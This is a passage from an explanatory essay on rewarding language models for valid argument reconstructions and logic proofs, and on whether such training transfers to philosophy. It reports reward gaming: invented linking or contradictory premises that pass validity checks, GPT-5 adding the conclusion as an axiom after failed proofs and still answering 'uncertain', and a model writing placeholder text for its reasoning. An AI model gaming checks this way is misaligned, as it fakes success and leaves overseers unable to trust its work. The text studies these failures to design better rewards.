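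The results on reconstruction itself are a warning for anyone who wants to use validity as a reward. After training on Arguinas, Qwen3-8B gave valid reconstructions 95% of the time, compared with 26% for the ordinary version without written reasoning and 11% with it. Yet the judge found the ordinary version's reconstructions more faithful in 64% of decided cases without reasoning and 59% with it. The two versions had different training histories, so Arguinas may not be responsible for the whole difference. But the Arguinas-trained version was trained on examples that had passed a faithfulness check, which a reward from the solver alone would not include.

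## Rewarding more than validity

If a trainer rewards valid reconstructions and nothing else, worthless arguments can earn full marks. Suppose a model has to list the premises and conclusion of this passage and formalize them:

> Sport fishing hurts animals, and people do it only for fun. Hurting animals without a good reason is wrong. So sport fishing is wrong.

The author has left out a premise, namely that fun alone is not a good reason to hurt an animal. Here are five submissions, all with the conclusion that sport fishing is wrong:

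- Honest: the three premises in the passage, plus "Fun alone is not a good reason to hurt an animal."
- Contradictory: "Some sport fishing hurts animals. No sport fishing hurts animals."
- Linking: the three premises in the passage, plus "If those three premises are true, sport fishing is wrong."
- Strengthened: "Sport fishing hurts animals. People do it only for fun. Hurting animals is wrong."
- Redefined: "Sport fishing hurts animals. People do it only for fun." A separate definition makes "wrong" mean "hurting an animal only for fun".

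All five are valid. The contradictory submission is valid because no situation makes both its premises true, so none makes them true and the conclusion false. Lean accepts it:

```
example (Act : Type) (Fishing Hurts Wrong : Act → Prop)
    (p1 : ∃ x, Fishing x ∧ Hurts x)
    (p2 : ∀ x, Fishing x → ¬ Hurts x) :
    ∀ x, Fishing x → Wrong x :=
  match p1 with
  | ⟨y, f, h⟩ => absurd h (p2 y f)
```

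The symbol ∃ means "there is". The same proof would work with "Compulsory" in place of "Wrong".

Four further checks separate the honest submission from the rest. A model finder tests whether the premises are consistent. A prover checks whether the conclusion still follows when each premise is removed in turn. A third program rejects any premise that merely restates the inference. Finally, a person or a language model compares the submission with the passage.

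| Submission | Valid | Consistent | Needs every premise | No restated inference | Matches the passage | Reward for validity alone | Reward for passing everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Contradictory | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Linking | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 1 | 0 |
| Strengthened | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
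| Redefined | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |

When validity is the only reward, all five score the same, so group relative policy optimization gives the model no training signal. The result is worse with a more realistic group. Suppose a model makes four honest attempts, two of them valid, and four attempts with a linking premise, which are always valid. The average score is 0.75, so every linking attempt is 0.25 above average and the two failed honest attempts are 0.75 below. Training therefore moves the model towards linking premises, because they never fail.

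### What each check misses

The model finder would pass a slightly different contradiction. "All sport fishing hurts animals" and "No sport fishing hurts animals" are both true in a world where nobody fishes for sport. These premises still imply that all sport fishing is wrong and that all of it is compulsory. A trainer can prevent this by requiring the model finder to find a situation that contains some sport fishing. Contradictions that depend on the meaning of words are harder to catch. "Alf is a bachelor" and "Alf has a wife" count as consistent until someone adds an axiom that bachelors have no wives.

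The deletion test catches the strengthened submission because its premise about fun is unnecessary. If all hurting is wrong, the motive makes no difference. But a model could pass by dropping that premise or joining it to another with "and". The test also penalizes a faithful reconstruction of an author who gives two independent reasons for a conclusion, since either reason can be deleted as long as the other stays. A trainer would have to let the model submit the two reasons as separate arguments.

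To find a restated inference, a program can build the sentence "if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true" and use a prover to check whether any premise is equivalent to it. This catches the linking submission, which hides the claim an angler is most likely to dispute, that fun alone is not a good reason. But it also catches "If Ana is over 18, she can vote; Ana is over 18; so she can vote", where the author wrote the flagged premise. The ban should therefore cover only premises the author left unstated. Even then, it would reject the linking premises that Ryu and colleagues deliberately add to arguments that were never meant to be valid. A model could also evade the check by adding something irrelevant to the premise, such as "and herons eat fish", so that the two sentences are no longer equivalent.

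A judge can catch the redefined submission only by comparing it with the passage and reading the definition. Without the definition, the submission looks like an ordinary summary that omits a premise. This check can work well. AAR, the peer-review engine mentioned earlier, uses a language model for it, and human annotators rated the faithfulness of its reconstructions at 4.5 out of 5 on average, according to *ReviewScore* (2025). But once a model does the judging, the reward is no longer checkable, and the judge can miss errors. In an example from *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026), a model formalized "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the judge did not notice.

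A trainer also has to decide how to combine the checks. If each of the five checks is worth 0.2, the linking and redefined submissions score 0.8. If no honest attempt in a group succeeds, those submissions could score highest, and training would reinforce them. Like the point-counting that favoured CDT, this scoring detail can steer a model. Rewarding only submissions that pass all five checks avoids this, but a weak model may then score zero on every attempt and learn nothing.

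### Begging the question

None of these checks shows whether an argument begs the question, meaning it assumes what it is supposed to prove. A program can detect a premise equivalent to the conclusion, as in the simplified version of Anselm's argument. But a broader test for whether the premises together entail the conclusion would flag every valid argument, because an argument is valid when its premises entail its conclusion.

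In a valid argument, each premise on its own also entails "if the other premises are true, the conclusion is true". So someone who accepts that fun alone is not a good reason to hurt an animal is committed to the linking premise in the linking submission. The linking premise is the weakest addition that makes an argument valid.

Compare two arguments:

- Everything Ana says is true. Ana says that the shop is closed. So the shop is closed.
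- Everything Ana says is true. Ana says that she is honest. So Ana is honest.

The argument about the shop is useful to anyone with good reason to trust Ana. The argument about honesty begs the question, because someone who doubts Ana's honesty has no reason to accept that everything she says is true. But both arguments have the same logical form. Their Lean files would differ only in a label, and the choice of label doesn't affect whether a proof checks. Any test based only on logical form must therefore give the same result for both.

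John Stuart Mill went further in 1843, arguing that every syllogism begs the question when offered as a proof. He thought nobody could be certain that all men are mortal while doubting whether a particular man is. The usual reply is that people can have separate grounds for each premise without having put the premises together. Premises can have consequences that surprise even experts, as the inconsistency of Gödel's axioms did.

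Whether an argument begs the question depends on what its audience accepts and why. A trainer can make part of this checkable by specifying what the audience believes. For example, the task might be to convince a reader who accepts ten listed claims but doubts an eleventh, and a program would check that every premise is on the list or follows from it. People would have to write the list, and the score would be only as good as the list.

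### Whether models already cheat

Kim and colleagues looked for such tricks in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 303 logic problems in English. For each problem, the model translated the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then tried to prove or disprove the theorem, or answered "uncertain". They found no systematic cheating when a model did all of this in one pass. They also asked the models to prove given answers, including wrong ones, and in some prompts hinted that a literal translation might not be enough. The models mostly reported failure rather than force a proof of a wrong answer.

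The results changed when a model had to settle on its axioms before starting the proof. GPT-5 added new axioms in 107 of 909 runs. After setting aside two cases with errors in the original problems, Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 classify the rest:

| What GPT-5 added | Cases |
|---|---|
| The conclusion itself | 59 |
| Common knowledge missing from the premises | 17 |
| A claim with no basis in the premises or common knowledge | 13 |
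| A contradiction | 12 |
| Other additions, including two judged faithful | 4 |

On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in only some runs, the runs with added axioms took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the others. It apparently added them after a proof had failed. In one case it assumed the conclusion and completed the proof, but still answered "uncertain".

DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed its axioms at the proof stage, but it made mistakes when it first wrote them. One problem had a premise about winning at a place and a conclusion about winning at an event held there. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the premise as if it were about the event, after writing in its reasoning that this reading "would make the theorem trivial". A trainer should lock the premises before the proof begins, because a program can then catch additions like GPT-5's by comparing the axioms before and after the proof.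 This comparison would still miss a mistranslation in the first version.

Kim and colleagues only prompted the models and did not train them on a reward for completed proofs, so their results offer limited reassurance about training. GPT-5 already added axioms in about 12% of the two-stage runs, and training on such a reward could make this more common.

### Betz's Argunauts

The philosopher Gregor Betz has trained a model on a reward that combines many of these checks. In *Argunauts* (2025), his announcement of the project, he explains why argument analysis is hard to teach by example. His models write their analyses in Argdown, a markup language for arguments, but he found only 266 files with Argdown code on GitHub, compared with 1.8 million for the common data format YAML. Analysts also don't agree on a single correct analysis, because a reconstruction that stays closer to the text is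 typically less plausible as an argument, and they balance faithfulness and plausibility differently. Betz doesn't expect much from large-scale human ratings either, since in his experience students and scholars are not very good at argument analysis themselves.

The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. According to *Argunauts Training Phase I* (2025), Betz first trained it on a million examples, half of them general instruction-following data. A phase of self-play followed. Betz (2025), in *Argunauts Training Phase III*, describes the reinforcement learning, which used 14 tasks. There were four core tasks:

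- Annotation: mark the claims in a text and which of them support or attack others.
- Mapping: draw these relations as a diagram.
- Informal reconstruction: list the premises and conclusion in English.
- Logical reconstruction: do the same with a formula for each line.

Six compound tasks combined two or three of these, and four sequential tasks started from the model's own answer to an easier one. About 40 programs each returned a pass or a fail, with a message explaining any error. For logical reconstruction, they checked that the syntax was correct, the formulas were well-formed, the argument was valid and no premise was logically irrelevant. The informal version had a weaker check for unused premises. In a sample from DebateLab's *argdown-feedback*, the code for these checks, the error message says a premise is "not explicitly used in any inferences", so a model could fix the error just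 by citing the premise. Another 40 or so scores measured qualities beyond correctness, such as whether labels were short or the premises fitted the source text.

The compound tasks were Betz's main guard against gaming, because several outputs that have to agree are harder to fake than one. If the model marks a sentence as a claim in the text, some line of its reconstruction must refer back to that sentence. If it marks one claim as supporting another, the reconstruction must contain a matching inference. The program also checks that the model has copied the source text without changing it.

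This would stop a model from ignoring the claims it had marked in the fishing passage. But authors leave premises out, so some lines in a reconstruction don't need a counterpart in the text, and a linking premise would still pass. The program also checks only that the references agree, so the strengthened premise "Hurting animals is wrong" would pass these coherence checks if it cited the sentence that only concerns hurting animals without a good reason.

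Betz's own sample solution includes a premise that, in English, is close to a linking premise, but the ban described above would allow it. The text is about Super PACs, groups that raise money for American election campaigns. His premises are that Super PACs are reshaping the election system, that they greatly increase their donors' power, and that if organizations of some type do both, the power of organized moneyed interests is growing. The last premise's formula is slightly stronger than the exact link between the other premises and the conclusion, so the two would fail a prover's equivalence check.

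### Learning from labelled mistakes

The untrained model scored zero on some of the tasks, so comparing right answers with wrong ones would have taught it nothing there. Betz instead adapted hindsight instruction relabelling, which turns a wrong answer into a right answer to a different instruction. He used direct preference optimization, a method that trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. These pairs are based on his arithmetic example:

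| Instruction | Preferred answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is 8 × 7? | 56 | 65 |
| What is 8 × 7? Mix up the digits. | 65 | 56 |
| What is 8 × 7? Make sure you give a number. | 65 | Yes |

The last pair works even if the model never produces 56. The pair about mixing up digits explains what was wrong with 65. Betz suspects that such explanations might keep a model from generalizing too broadly from an imperfect reward, but he calls this a hunch and did not test it separately.

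When all of the model's first attempts failed, it received the error message, wrote advice as if to a student, and revised its answer. Betz then made further pairs by comparing revisions with the original answers, and by comparing advice that led to better revisions with advice that didn't.

The model's current performance determined what it practised next. Betz reserved 10% of the exercises for the core tasks and assigned the rest to the hardest task. Each task passed some of its exercises down to the easier tasks it depended on, according to how often the model failed those. Suppose a task with 100 exercises depends on annotation, where the model succeeds 90% of the time, and logical reconstruction, where it succeeds 20% of the time. The worse failure rate is 80%, so the task keeps 20 exercises and passes down 80. Annotation receives about 9 of these and logical reconstruction about 71,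 in proportion to their failure rates of 10% and 80%.

### What the model learned

Betz set the training to run for 128 epochs of 512 exercises each. The model began to succeed at informal reconstruction around epoch 4 and at logical reconstruction around epoch 20, after roughly 10,000 exercises across all tasks. Well before epoch 20, it was making fewer errors of certain kinds in logical reconstruction, which Betz attributes to practice on other tasks or to learning from mistakes. Around epoch 40 it began to produce maps that agreed with its annotations, though less reliably. Performance on a task often dropped when training moved to other tasks, then recovered when training returned to it.

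The model did not learn to produce an annotation and a logical reconstruction that agreed with each other. Agreement between the two would tie formulas to sentences in the source, so the experiment doesn't show that the coherence guard works where gaming validity is the main concern. Betz planned to try again with more precise instructions.

The gains also did not carry over to conversation. Betz gave the model a text arguing that school uniforms reduce crime and bullying, and it replied that the text contained no argument to map. When he insisted, it gave three premises about bullying and belonging and concluded that uniforms deter crime. He asked for a premise to connect them, and it added that a positive school environment contributes to a safer one, which still does not link uniforms to crime. Betz concluded that better scores on the tasks do not translate directly into better chats,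 and that the model would probably need a final round of ordinary instruction training. This was one conversation with a compressed development version of the model, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

The article listed benchmark results as "coming soon", but none seem to have followed. DebateLab at KIT, Betz's research group, later worked on a dataset called argunauts-thinking, but the group's list of models includes no Argunaut newer than the one from July 2025. The evidence of learning therefore comes from Betz's own tasks, scored by checks like those used in training. It shows that an 8-billion-parameter model can learn to satisfy many formal requirements at once, but it is little evidence of whether the model's reconstructions are good.

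### Rewarding answers or steps

Betz's checks mostly apply to a finished analysis. Another approach is to check each step of the reasoning. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediates* (Chen, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 769 true-or-false logic problems.

One version of the model earned a reward of 1 for a right answer, regardless of its reasoning. The other earned 1 for a right answer only if a prover could verify every step, and 0.3 if any step failed. Each step could rely on at most four premises or earlier steps, so that the model could not leave the whole problem to the prover in one step. Both methods were also tested on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judged whether the written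 reasoning was valid.

| Test | What earned full reward | Right answer | Right answer with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard logic problems | Answer | 91.3% | 22.0% |
| Hard logic problems | Answer and every step | 93.0% | 76.1% |
| Harder, newly generated problems | Answer | 87.0% | 11.9% |
| Harder, newly generated problems | Answer and every step | 91.9% | 56.1% |
| Knights and knaves, eight people | Answer | 94.3% | 47.9% |
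| Knights and knaves, eight people | Answer and every step | 97.4% | 80.9% |

Someone who saw only the answers would hardly notice a difference between the two models. In one case, the answer-rewarded model mistakenly concluded that a character called Alvaro had overcome a challenge, because he was facing adversity and was either staying motivated or pursuing his goals. That is a reasonable guess about a story, but it doesn't follow from the premises. In effect, the model had added an unstated premise, as in the strengthened submission.

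The last column depends on a judge, so Chen and colleagues checked ten outputs from each model by hand. They found the judge accurate on the answer-rewarded model and slightly too strict on the step-rewarded one. But five of the ten step-rewarded outputs contained an invalid deduction. The prover checks only the structured list of steps, which may not cover everything in the prose. Asking the model to write full Lean proofs did not solve this. The model earned the maximum reward on only 13.8% of the hard problems, and the few proofs that worked were usually a single general-purpose command with little connection to the written reasoning.

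Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, also found that correct answers can come from faulty reasoning. Formal checks disproved 39.3% of the steps in reasoning that reached correct answers and 52.4% in reasoning that reached wrong ones. These figures depend on how accurately each step was translated into formal language, so some of the disproved steps may have been correct in the original English.

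Cao and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write formal checks as it reasoned and to use the results before continuing. It averaged 51.9 on six tests of logic, mathematics and general reasoning, while a model trained on the same problems without formal checks averaged 37.0. That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the ordinary instruction-tuned version of the same model averaged 43.7 without any of this training. Most of the gain came from imitating worked examples, which had brought the average to 49.8 before reinforcement learning.

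The reward formula in their experiment scores only the final answer and the format, so the experiment does not test step rewards. The formal checks give the model feedback while it works, but a disproved step does not lower the reward if the answer is right. Cao and colleagues also found that requiring a formal verdict after every module of reasoning made the model worse at mathematics. Instead of adding two numbers, it would propose a sum and use a solver to confirm it. It did better when it could calculate directly and choose when to verify.

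Chen and colleagues' results are therefore the better evidence for rewarding steps. But their problems supplied the premises in formal notation, so the model could not invent or strengthen a premise when setting up the problem. With the fishing passage, it would have to write the premises itself. Every step from the linking submission's premises to its conclusion is valid, so a step reward would give that submission full marks.

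## Transfer: whether checkable training improves other philosophical reasoning

A model rewarded for valid proofs and correct countermodels until it rarely fails has improved at those tasks. It may also have improved at other problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, or even at philosophy that nobody has formalized. Strong evidence for one of these three claims may not settle the others.

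| Claim | Evidence it needs | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the trained task | New problems of the same kind, some harder than any in training | Test problems so similar to the training problems that memory is enough |
| Transfer to other checkable tasks | Different problems with answer keys, and a comparison model with the same amount of other training | A model that has only learned to write longer answers or follow a format |
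| Transfer to open philosophy | Expert ratings of the model's judgements or arguments before and after training, with a similar comparison model | A more polished style that earns higher ratings |

Models often improve on the task they are trained on. For example, Betz's Argunaut learned to pass many formal checks it had initially failed. Experiments on transfer have produced conflicting results.

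### From knights and knaves to competition mathematics

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight. Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Zoey were a knight, Oliver would be a knave, and both halves of his statement would be false. That would make the whole statement true, but a knave cannot make a true statement. So Zoey is a knave and Oliver is a knight.

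Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, a model with 7 billion parameters, on fewer than 5,000 generated puzzles with three to seven characters. A program gave 2 points for a fully correct answer and subtracted 1.5 for a wrong one or 2 for one it couldn't parse. It also added a point if the model put its reasoning and its answer in separate sections, as required, and subtracted a point if it didn't. Under early versions of this format rule, the model sometimes skipped the reasoning or wrote "thinking process here" in its place, so the researchers tightened the rule.

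Average accuracy on puzzles with two to eight characters rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight characters, more than any training puzzle had, it rose from 1% to 67%. A random guess would be right once in 256 attempts, so this is strong evidence of a gain on the trained task.

Xie and colleagues then tested the model on problems from two American mathematics competitions, the AIME and the easier AMC, and report improvements of 125% and 38%. The AIME figure corresponds to a rise from only 4 correct answers to 9, and the AMC count rose from 29 to about 40. At successive points in training the AIME count was 4, 3, 6, 6, 8 and 10, so a difference of one or two problems means little. The test covered four years of the AIME, which has 30 problems a year. If it used all 120, the trained model still got more than 90% of them wrong.

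The improvement is probably real, since both counts rose, but it doesn't show that logic puzzles in particular were responsible. The trained model was compared with the same model before training, and no other model was trained as much on different material. During training, the average response grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and the model began to check its work and try alternatives. These habits would help with competition problems whatever material the model had learned them from. They might help with philosophy too, although checking works best where there is a clear test for an error.

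### Rewarding valid steps

Xu, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LogicReward*, include a comparison of the kind that Logic-RL lacks. They took about 6,000 questions from eight collections of logic and everyday inference problems, and had Qwen3-8B and GPT-4o write a total of eight answers to each. Half of an answer's score depended on whether the final answer was correct. The other half depended on its reasoning steps, and each step had to pass two tests:

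- Do the premises it uses match the premises in the question? A program measured how similar the wording was.
- Does its conclusion follow? A language model translated the step into Isabelle, adding unstated assumptions where necessary, and Isabelle checked the inference.

For example, the step from "A man gives a speech at a costume party" to "A man is public speaking" passes only once someone adds that giving a speech is a way of speaking in public. If a translation was not well-formed, the score was based on the model's confidence in its own wording instead. This happened often, since only 39.5% of translations were well-formed before a round of repairs, so the reasoning score was only partly a formal check.

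The model was first trained with supervised learning to imitate the highest-scoring answer to each question, then with direct preference optimization to prefer that answer to the lowest-scoring one. The formal checks therefore determined the training data in advance but did not score the answers the model gave during training.

On new questions from the same eight collections, Llama 3.1 8B improved from an average of 61.1 to 68.9, and Qwen3-8B from 81.2 to 86.9. These averages come from the eight separate scores. The overall averages that Xu and colleagues print do not match them, and show a larger gain for Llama and a smaller one for Qwen3. They then gave Llama three tests of kinds it had not trained on:

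| Test | Before training | Trained on answers chosen by final result | Trained on answers chosen by LogicReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.1 | 55.3 | 58.3 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.4 | 81.8 | 82.4 |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 50.5 | 62.4 | 64.1 |

Choosing answers by their final result accounts for most of the gain on all three tests. Checking the logic added 3.0 points on BIG-Bench Hard, 0.6 on GSM8K and 1.7 on CommonsenseQA. Even the gain in the middle column may have little to do with logic, because Llama was trained to imitate answers from models that were mostly stronger.

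Xu and colleagues attribute the gain on CommonsenseQA to the unstated assumptions that their method spells out. But training on answers chosen by their final result produced nearly the whole gain, so the assumptions can account for at most a couple of points. This limits what the result suggests about philosophy, where finding an author's unstated assumptions is a central skill.

They also read samples of correct answers and found that the reasoning supported the answer in 68% of cases for the LogicReward model, compared with 57% for Qwen3-8B and 43% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 of the same size. This agrees with the step-reward results of Chen and colleagues, where the reasoning improved much more than the answers did. A test that scores only final answers could therefore miss an improvement in how a model argues.

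### Ten thousand proofs and no general gain

In *Synthetically generated proofs in Propositional Logic and Language Model reasoning performance*, Marchiafava, Sen and Moua found no general gain from training language models on logic proofs. They generated random formulas from four letters and used E, an automated theorem prover, to check whether one followed from another. When it did, E produced a proof by contradiction, which assumes the conclusion is false and derives an impossibility. After a program rewrote the steps in English, they trained two versions of the language model Qwen2 to imitate 10,000 of these proofs.

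| Test | Qwen2 7B, before → after | Qwen2 1.5B, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 80.1 → 78.1 | 43.3 → 22.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU-Redux) | 67.5 → 67.0 | 41.1 → 38.5 |
| Predicting what code does (CRUXEval) | 37.9 → 36.9 | 9.9 → 11.3 |
| Logic grid puzzles (ZebraLogic) | 8.4 → 7.1 | 2.8 → 1.4 |

Scores fell in seven of the eight comparisons. Most of the changes are small enough to be chance, since one point on the code test is only eight questions out of 800. But the smaller model's score in school mathematics fell by almost half, so the training probably damaged abilities the model already had.

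Marchiafava and colleagues do not report whether either model got better at the proofs, so it is unclear whether the models learned to write them without any benefit elsewhere or learned very little. The researchers also discarded every pair in which the conclusion didn't follow, so the models got no practice noticing bad arguments.

### Why the results differ

Marchiafava and colleagues suggest that propositional logic is too simple, since many of their tests require reasoning with "every" and "some". That can't be the whole explanation, because knights-and-knaves puzzles also need only propositional logic, and practice on them was associated with better results in competition mathematics.

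The training method may also explain why the results differ. Logic-RL rewarded answers the model had written itself, so the model could keep its usual way of reasoning and drop what didn't work. The proof training replaced that way of reasoning by having the model imitate a theorem prover's steps in stiff English. Xie and colleagues also conclude that imitation relies heavily on memorizing the training problems, while reinforcement learning generalizes better. But LogicReward and the Arguinas training on reconstructed arguments also used imitation, and both improved most scores on other tasks. Their models imitated ordinary written reasoning about many subjects, so the content of the examples may matter as much as the method.

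The experiments also used different models. Qwen2.5 is a later series than Qwen2 and may already have had mathematical ability that a habit of checking brought out. Neither experiment can test this, because each used only one series.

Some tests may also have resembled the training more than others. In both competition mathematics and truth-teller puzzles, it helps to try a possibility and abandon it if it leads to a contradiction. By contrast, many questions about history or medicine depend on facts that logic can't supply. LogicReward's training questions included some about everyday events and school science, so CommonsenseQA was more familiar than its listing as an unseen task suggests.

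A trained skill can fail when only the format of the task changes. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey et al., 2026) compared several ways of making models cautious about gambles. Some of the models learned from multiple-choice questions with worked answers. When they had to choose how much to stake without a list of options, these models often answered in the template from training and staked the whole budget. A person who understood why caution was sensible would not have done this. A model that judges validity well in a standard exercise could likewise miss the same fallacy in the middle of an essay.

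To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to train three copies of the same model and run identical tests on all of them. One copy would be trained on logic problems by reward, another on the same problems by imitation, and the third on something unrelated for an equal amount of training. For philosophy, the tests would also have to include questions without an answer key, which Logic-RL, LogicReward and the proof experiment all leave out.

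### Measuring judgement on open questions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) developed such a test in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They call a question conceptual if nobody has a settled answer or an accepted method for finding one, but people can still make progress by arguing. Their idea is that experts often agree about an argument's quality even when they disagree about its conclusion. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism, for instance, can agree that an objection is serious, or that it misses the point because the author has already answered it.

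One text in the dataset claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises:

- Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
- All of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true.
- So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The argument is valid, and the dispute is about whether both premises are purely factual. One objection is that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1, because that premise only reports what Aunt Dahlia believes. Claude Opus 4 gave it 0.9. Another objection is that the moral claim is hidden in the premise that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, which implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. The same experts rated this one 0.95, 1 and 1. A proof checker would not have helped, since it would accept the argument as valid without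 identifying which premise contains the moral claim.

The experts also rate more specific qualities of each objection, including centrality (how much the point under attack matters to the text) and strength (how well the attack succeeds). Other ratings cover whether the objection's claims are correct, whether it is clear, how much irrelevant material it contains and whether it sticks to one issue.

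The dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), has since grown to 560 texts and 1,461 objections. It is the main part of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026. They work mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and developed the index with Anthropic.

| Part | Weight | What the model does | How its answers are graded | Estimated ceiling |
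|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 60% | Rates objections to short texts | Agreement with expert ratings | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | 20% | Gives probabilities or preferences on related questions | A test of whether the answers are consistent | 100 |
| DTBench | 20% | Answers multiple-choice questions on Newcomb-like problems | An answer key | About 100 |

According to Epoch AI, the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. A perfect judge would score only about 85, because the experts' ratings are somewhat noisy. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the objections and was the only rater for many of them, so the score largely measures agreement with one careful philosopher. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the objections, and Cooper and colleagues report that raters agree with one another much more than models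 agree with them.

ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) compares a model's answers to related questions. If a model gives a probability of 0.6 to the claim that fish feel pain, it should not give 0.7 to the claim that fish feel pain and that their pain matters morally. Models generated nearly 14,000 such tests, and the index uses the 567 that the researchers checked. Once the tests exist, a program can grade answers to ACCoRD and DTBench without judging their quality. These two parts of the index could therefore supply checkable rewards, and LMCA could show whether training on them improved anything else.

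On August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest overall score, 73.6 ± 2.1. The estimated ceiling for the whole index is 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91. Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start approaching the ceiling on LMCA in about a year.

### Do decision-theory scores go with the rest?

The announcement of the index gives no correlation between its parts. The best DTBench scores are close to the ceiling, but the best scores on LMCA and ACCoRD are well below theirs. So a model can answer questions about what decision theories recommend almost perfectly and still often misjudge an objection or contradict itself. LMCA may be harder than DTBench, though, and the skills they test could still improve together.

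Skill in decision theory and skill in judging arguments probably do rise together across models, because more capable models tend to do better at both. The ranking of models on an earlier version of LMCA broadly followed their general ability. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* recounts a similar finding from 2024, that models with higher scores on general tests were more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem. These correlations are little evidence of transfer, because general ability could produce them without it. Finding out whether practice in decision theory improves the judgement of arguments requires training a model on decision theory and then testing how well it judges arguments.

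### Indirect evidence about open philosophy

Cooper and colleagues found some evidence about transfer by comparing models with and without "thinking", the long written reasoning that companies develop largely through checkable rewards. They measured how often a model ranked two objections to the same text in the wrong order, counting serious mistakes more heavily. Random ranking had an error of 0.173, and the best model, GPT-5, had an error of 0.080.

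In ten pairs of otherwise similar models, thinking reduced the error in six, increased it in three and made no difference in one. For Claude Opus 4.1 the error fell from 0.090 to 0.086, and for Claude Sonnet 4 it rose from 0.098 to 0.112. The margins of error are about 0.02, so these differences could easily be due to chance. Cooper and colleagues guess that models learn to think mainly by training on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

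The comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the pairs are a single model with thinking switched on or off, and switching it off doesn't undo the training. If checkable rewards had improved the model's judgement in general, both versions would benefit. The four pairs of separate models, such as the thinking and ordinary versions of Qwen3, are more informative. The thinking model did better in three of them, by at most 0.015.

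The same ranking gives some evidence for transfer. OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and GPT-5 had errors of 0.094 and 0.080, while its ordinary models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 had 0.146 and 0.127. But o1, an earlier reasoning model, had an error of 0.122, barely better than GPT-4.1. The models also differ in more than their use of checkable rewards, and all date from 2025 or earlier.

Evidence from practical work suggests that skill at checkable problems does not transfer fully to judgement. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2026 report by METR, an organization that tests AI systems, which found that AI agents had much worse judgement than human experts but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to check.

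Dhoot and colleagues ran an experiment close to the one that would settle the question. In their main method, they gave a model a written description of a cautious character, then trained a copy without the description to behave the same way. They ran LMCA and DTBench on four models before and after this training. Conceptual reasoning was largely unchanged, though agreement with EDT fell somewhat on all four models and agreement with CDT rose on three. The researchers used no checkable reward, so the result doesn't test the transfer claim. Another team could test it by running the same benchmarks before and after training on proofs and countermodels.

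That team would have to interpret an improvement carefully, because a trained model could score higher by recognizing whether a researcher or a language model wrote an objection. In the version of LMCA described in the 2026 paper, long objections by the researchers were almost always strong, and objections by language models were disproportionately weak. A fairer test would also have the model write new objections for experts to rate without knowing who wrote them.

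Training can also change a model's philosophical views without improving its philosophical reasoning, as the shift towards CDT in the Kimi experiment showed. Someone who tested only whether a model's answers had changed could mistake such a shift for transfer of skill.

### The case for expecting transfer

The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, argues that competence in philosophy may arrive without anyone training for it. The argument rests on an analogy with human evolution:

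1. Evolution did not reward true philosophical beliefs. Nobody had more children because they gave the right answer to Newcomb's problem.
2. It rewarded reproduction, and this favoured a general ability to reason.
3. That ability nevertheless let people discover philosophical truths.
4. Training an AI to reason well about other things might therefore also produce an AI that reasons well about philosophy.

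The third step assumes that people have philosophical knowledge. Bentham's Bulldog defends this with claims that nobody can verify but almost everyone accepts, such as that the universe was not created five minutes ago with the appearance of great age, and that stars presumably still exist after moving beyond the visible universe. The post also gives more contested examples, including that average utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by average wellbeing, is false and that the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem is one third. If people can learn such things without an answer key, an AI might too.

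One might object that an AI lacks something humans use in philosophy. For example, perhaps only a being that has felt pain can understand why pain is bad. Bentham's Bulldog replies that models trained on human writing will probably pick up many human intuitions, and that if consciousness is necessary, people could build conscious AIs to do the philosophy.

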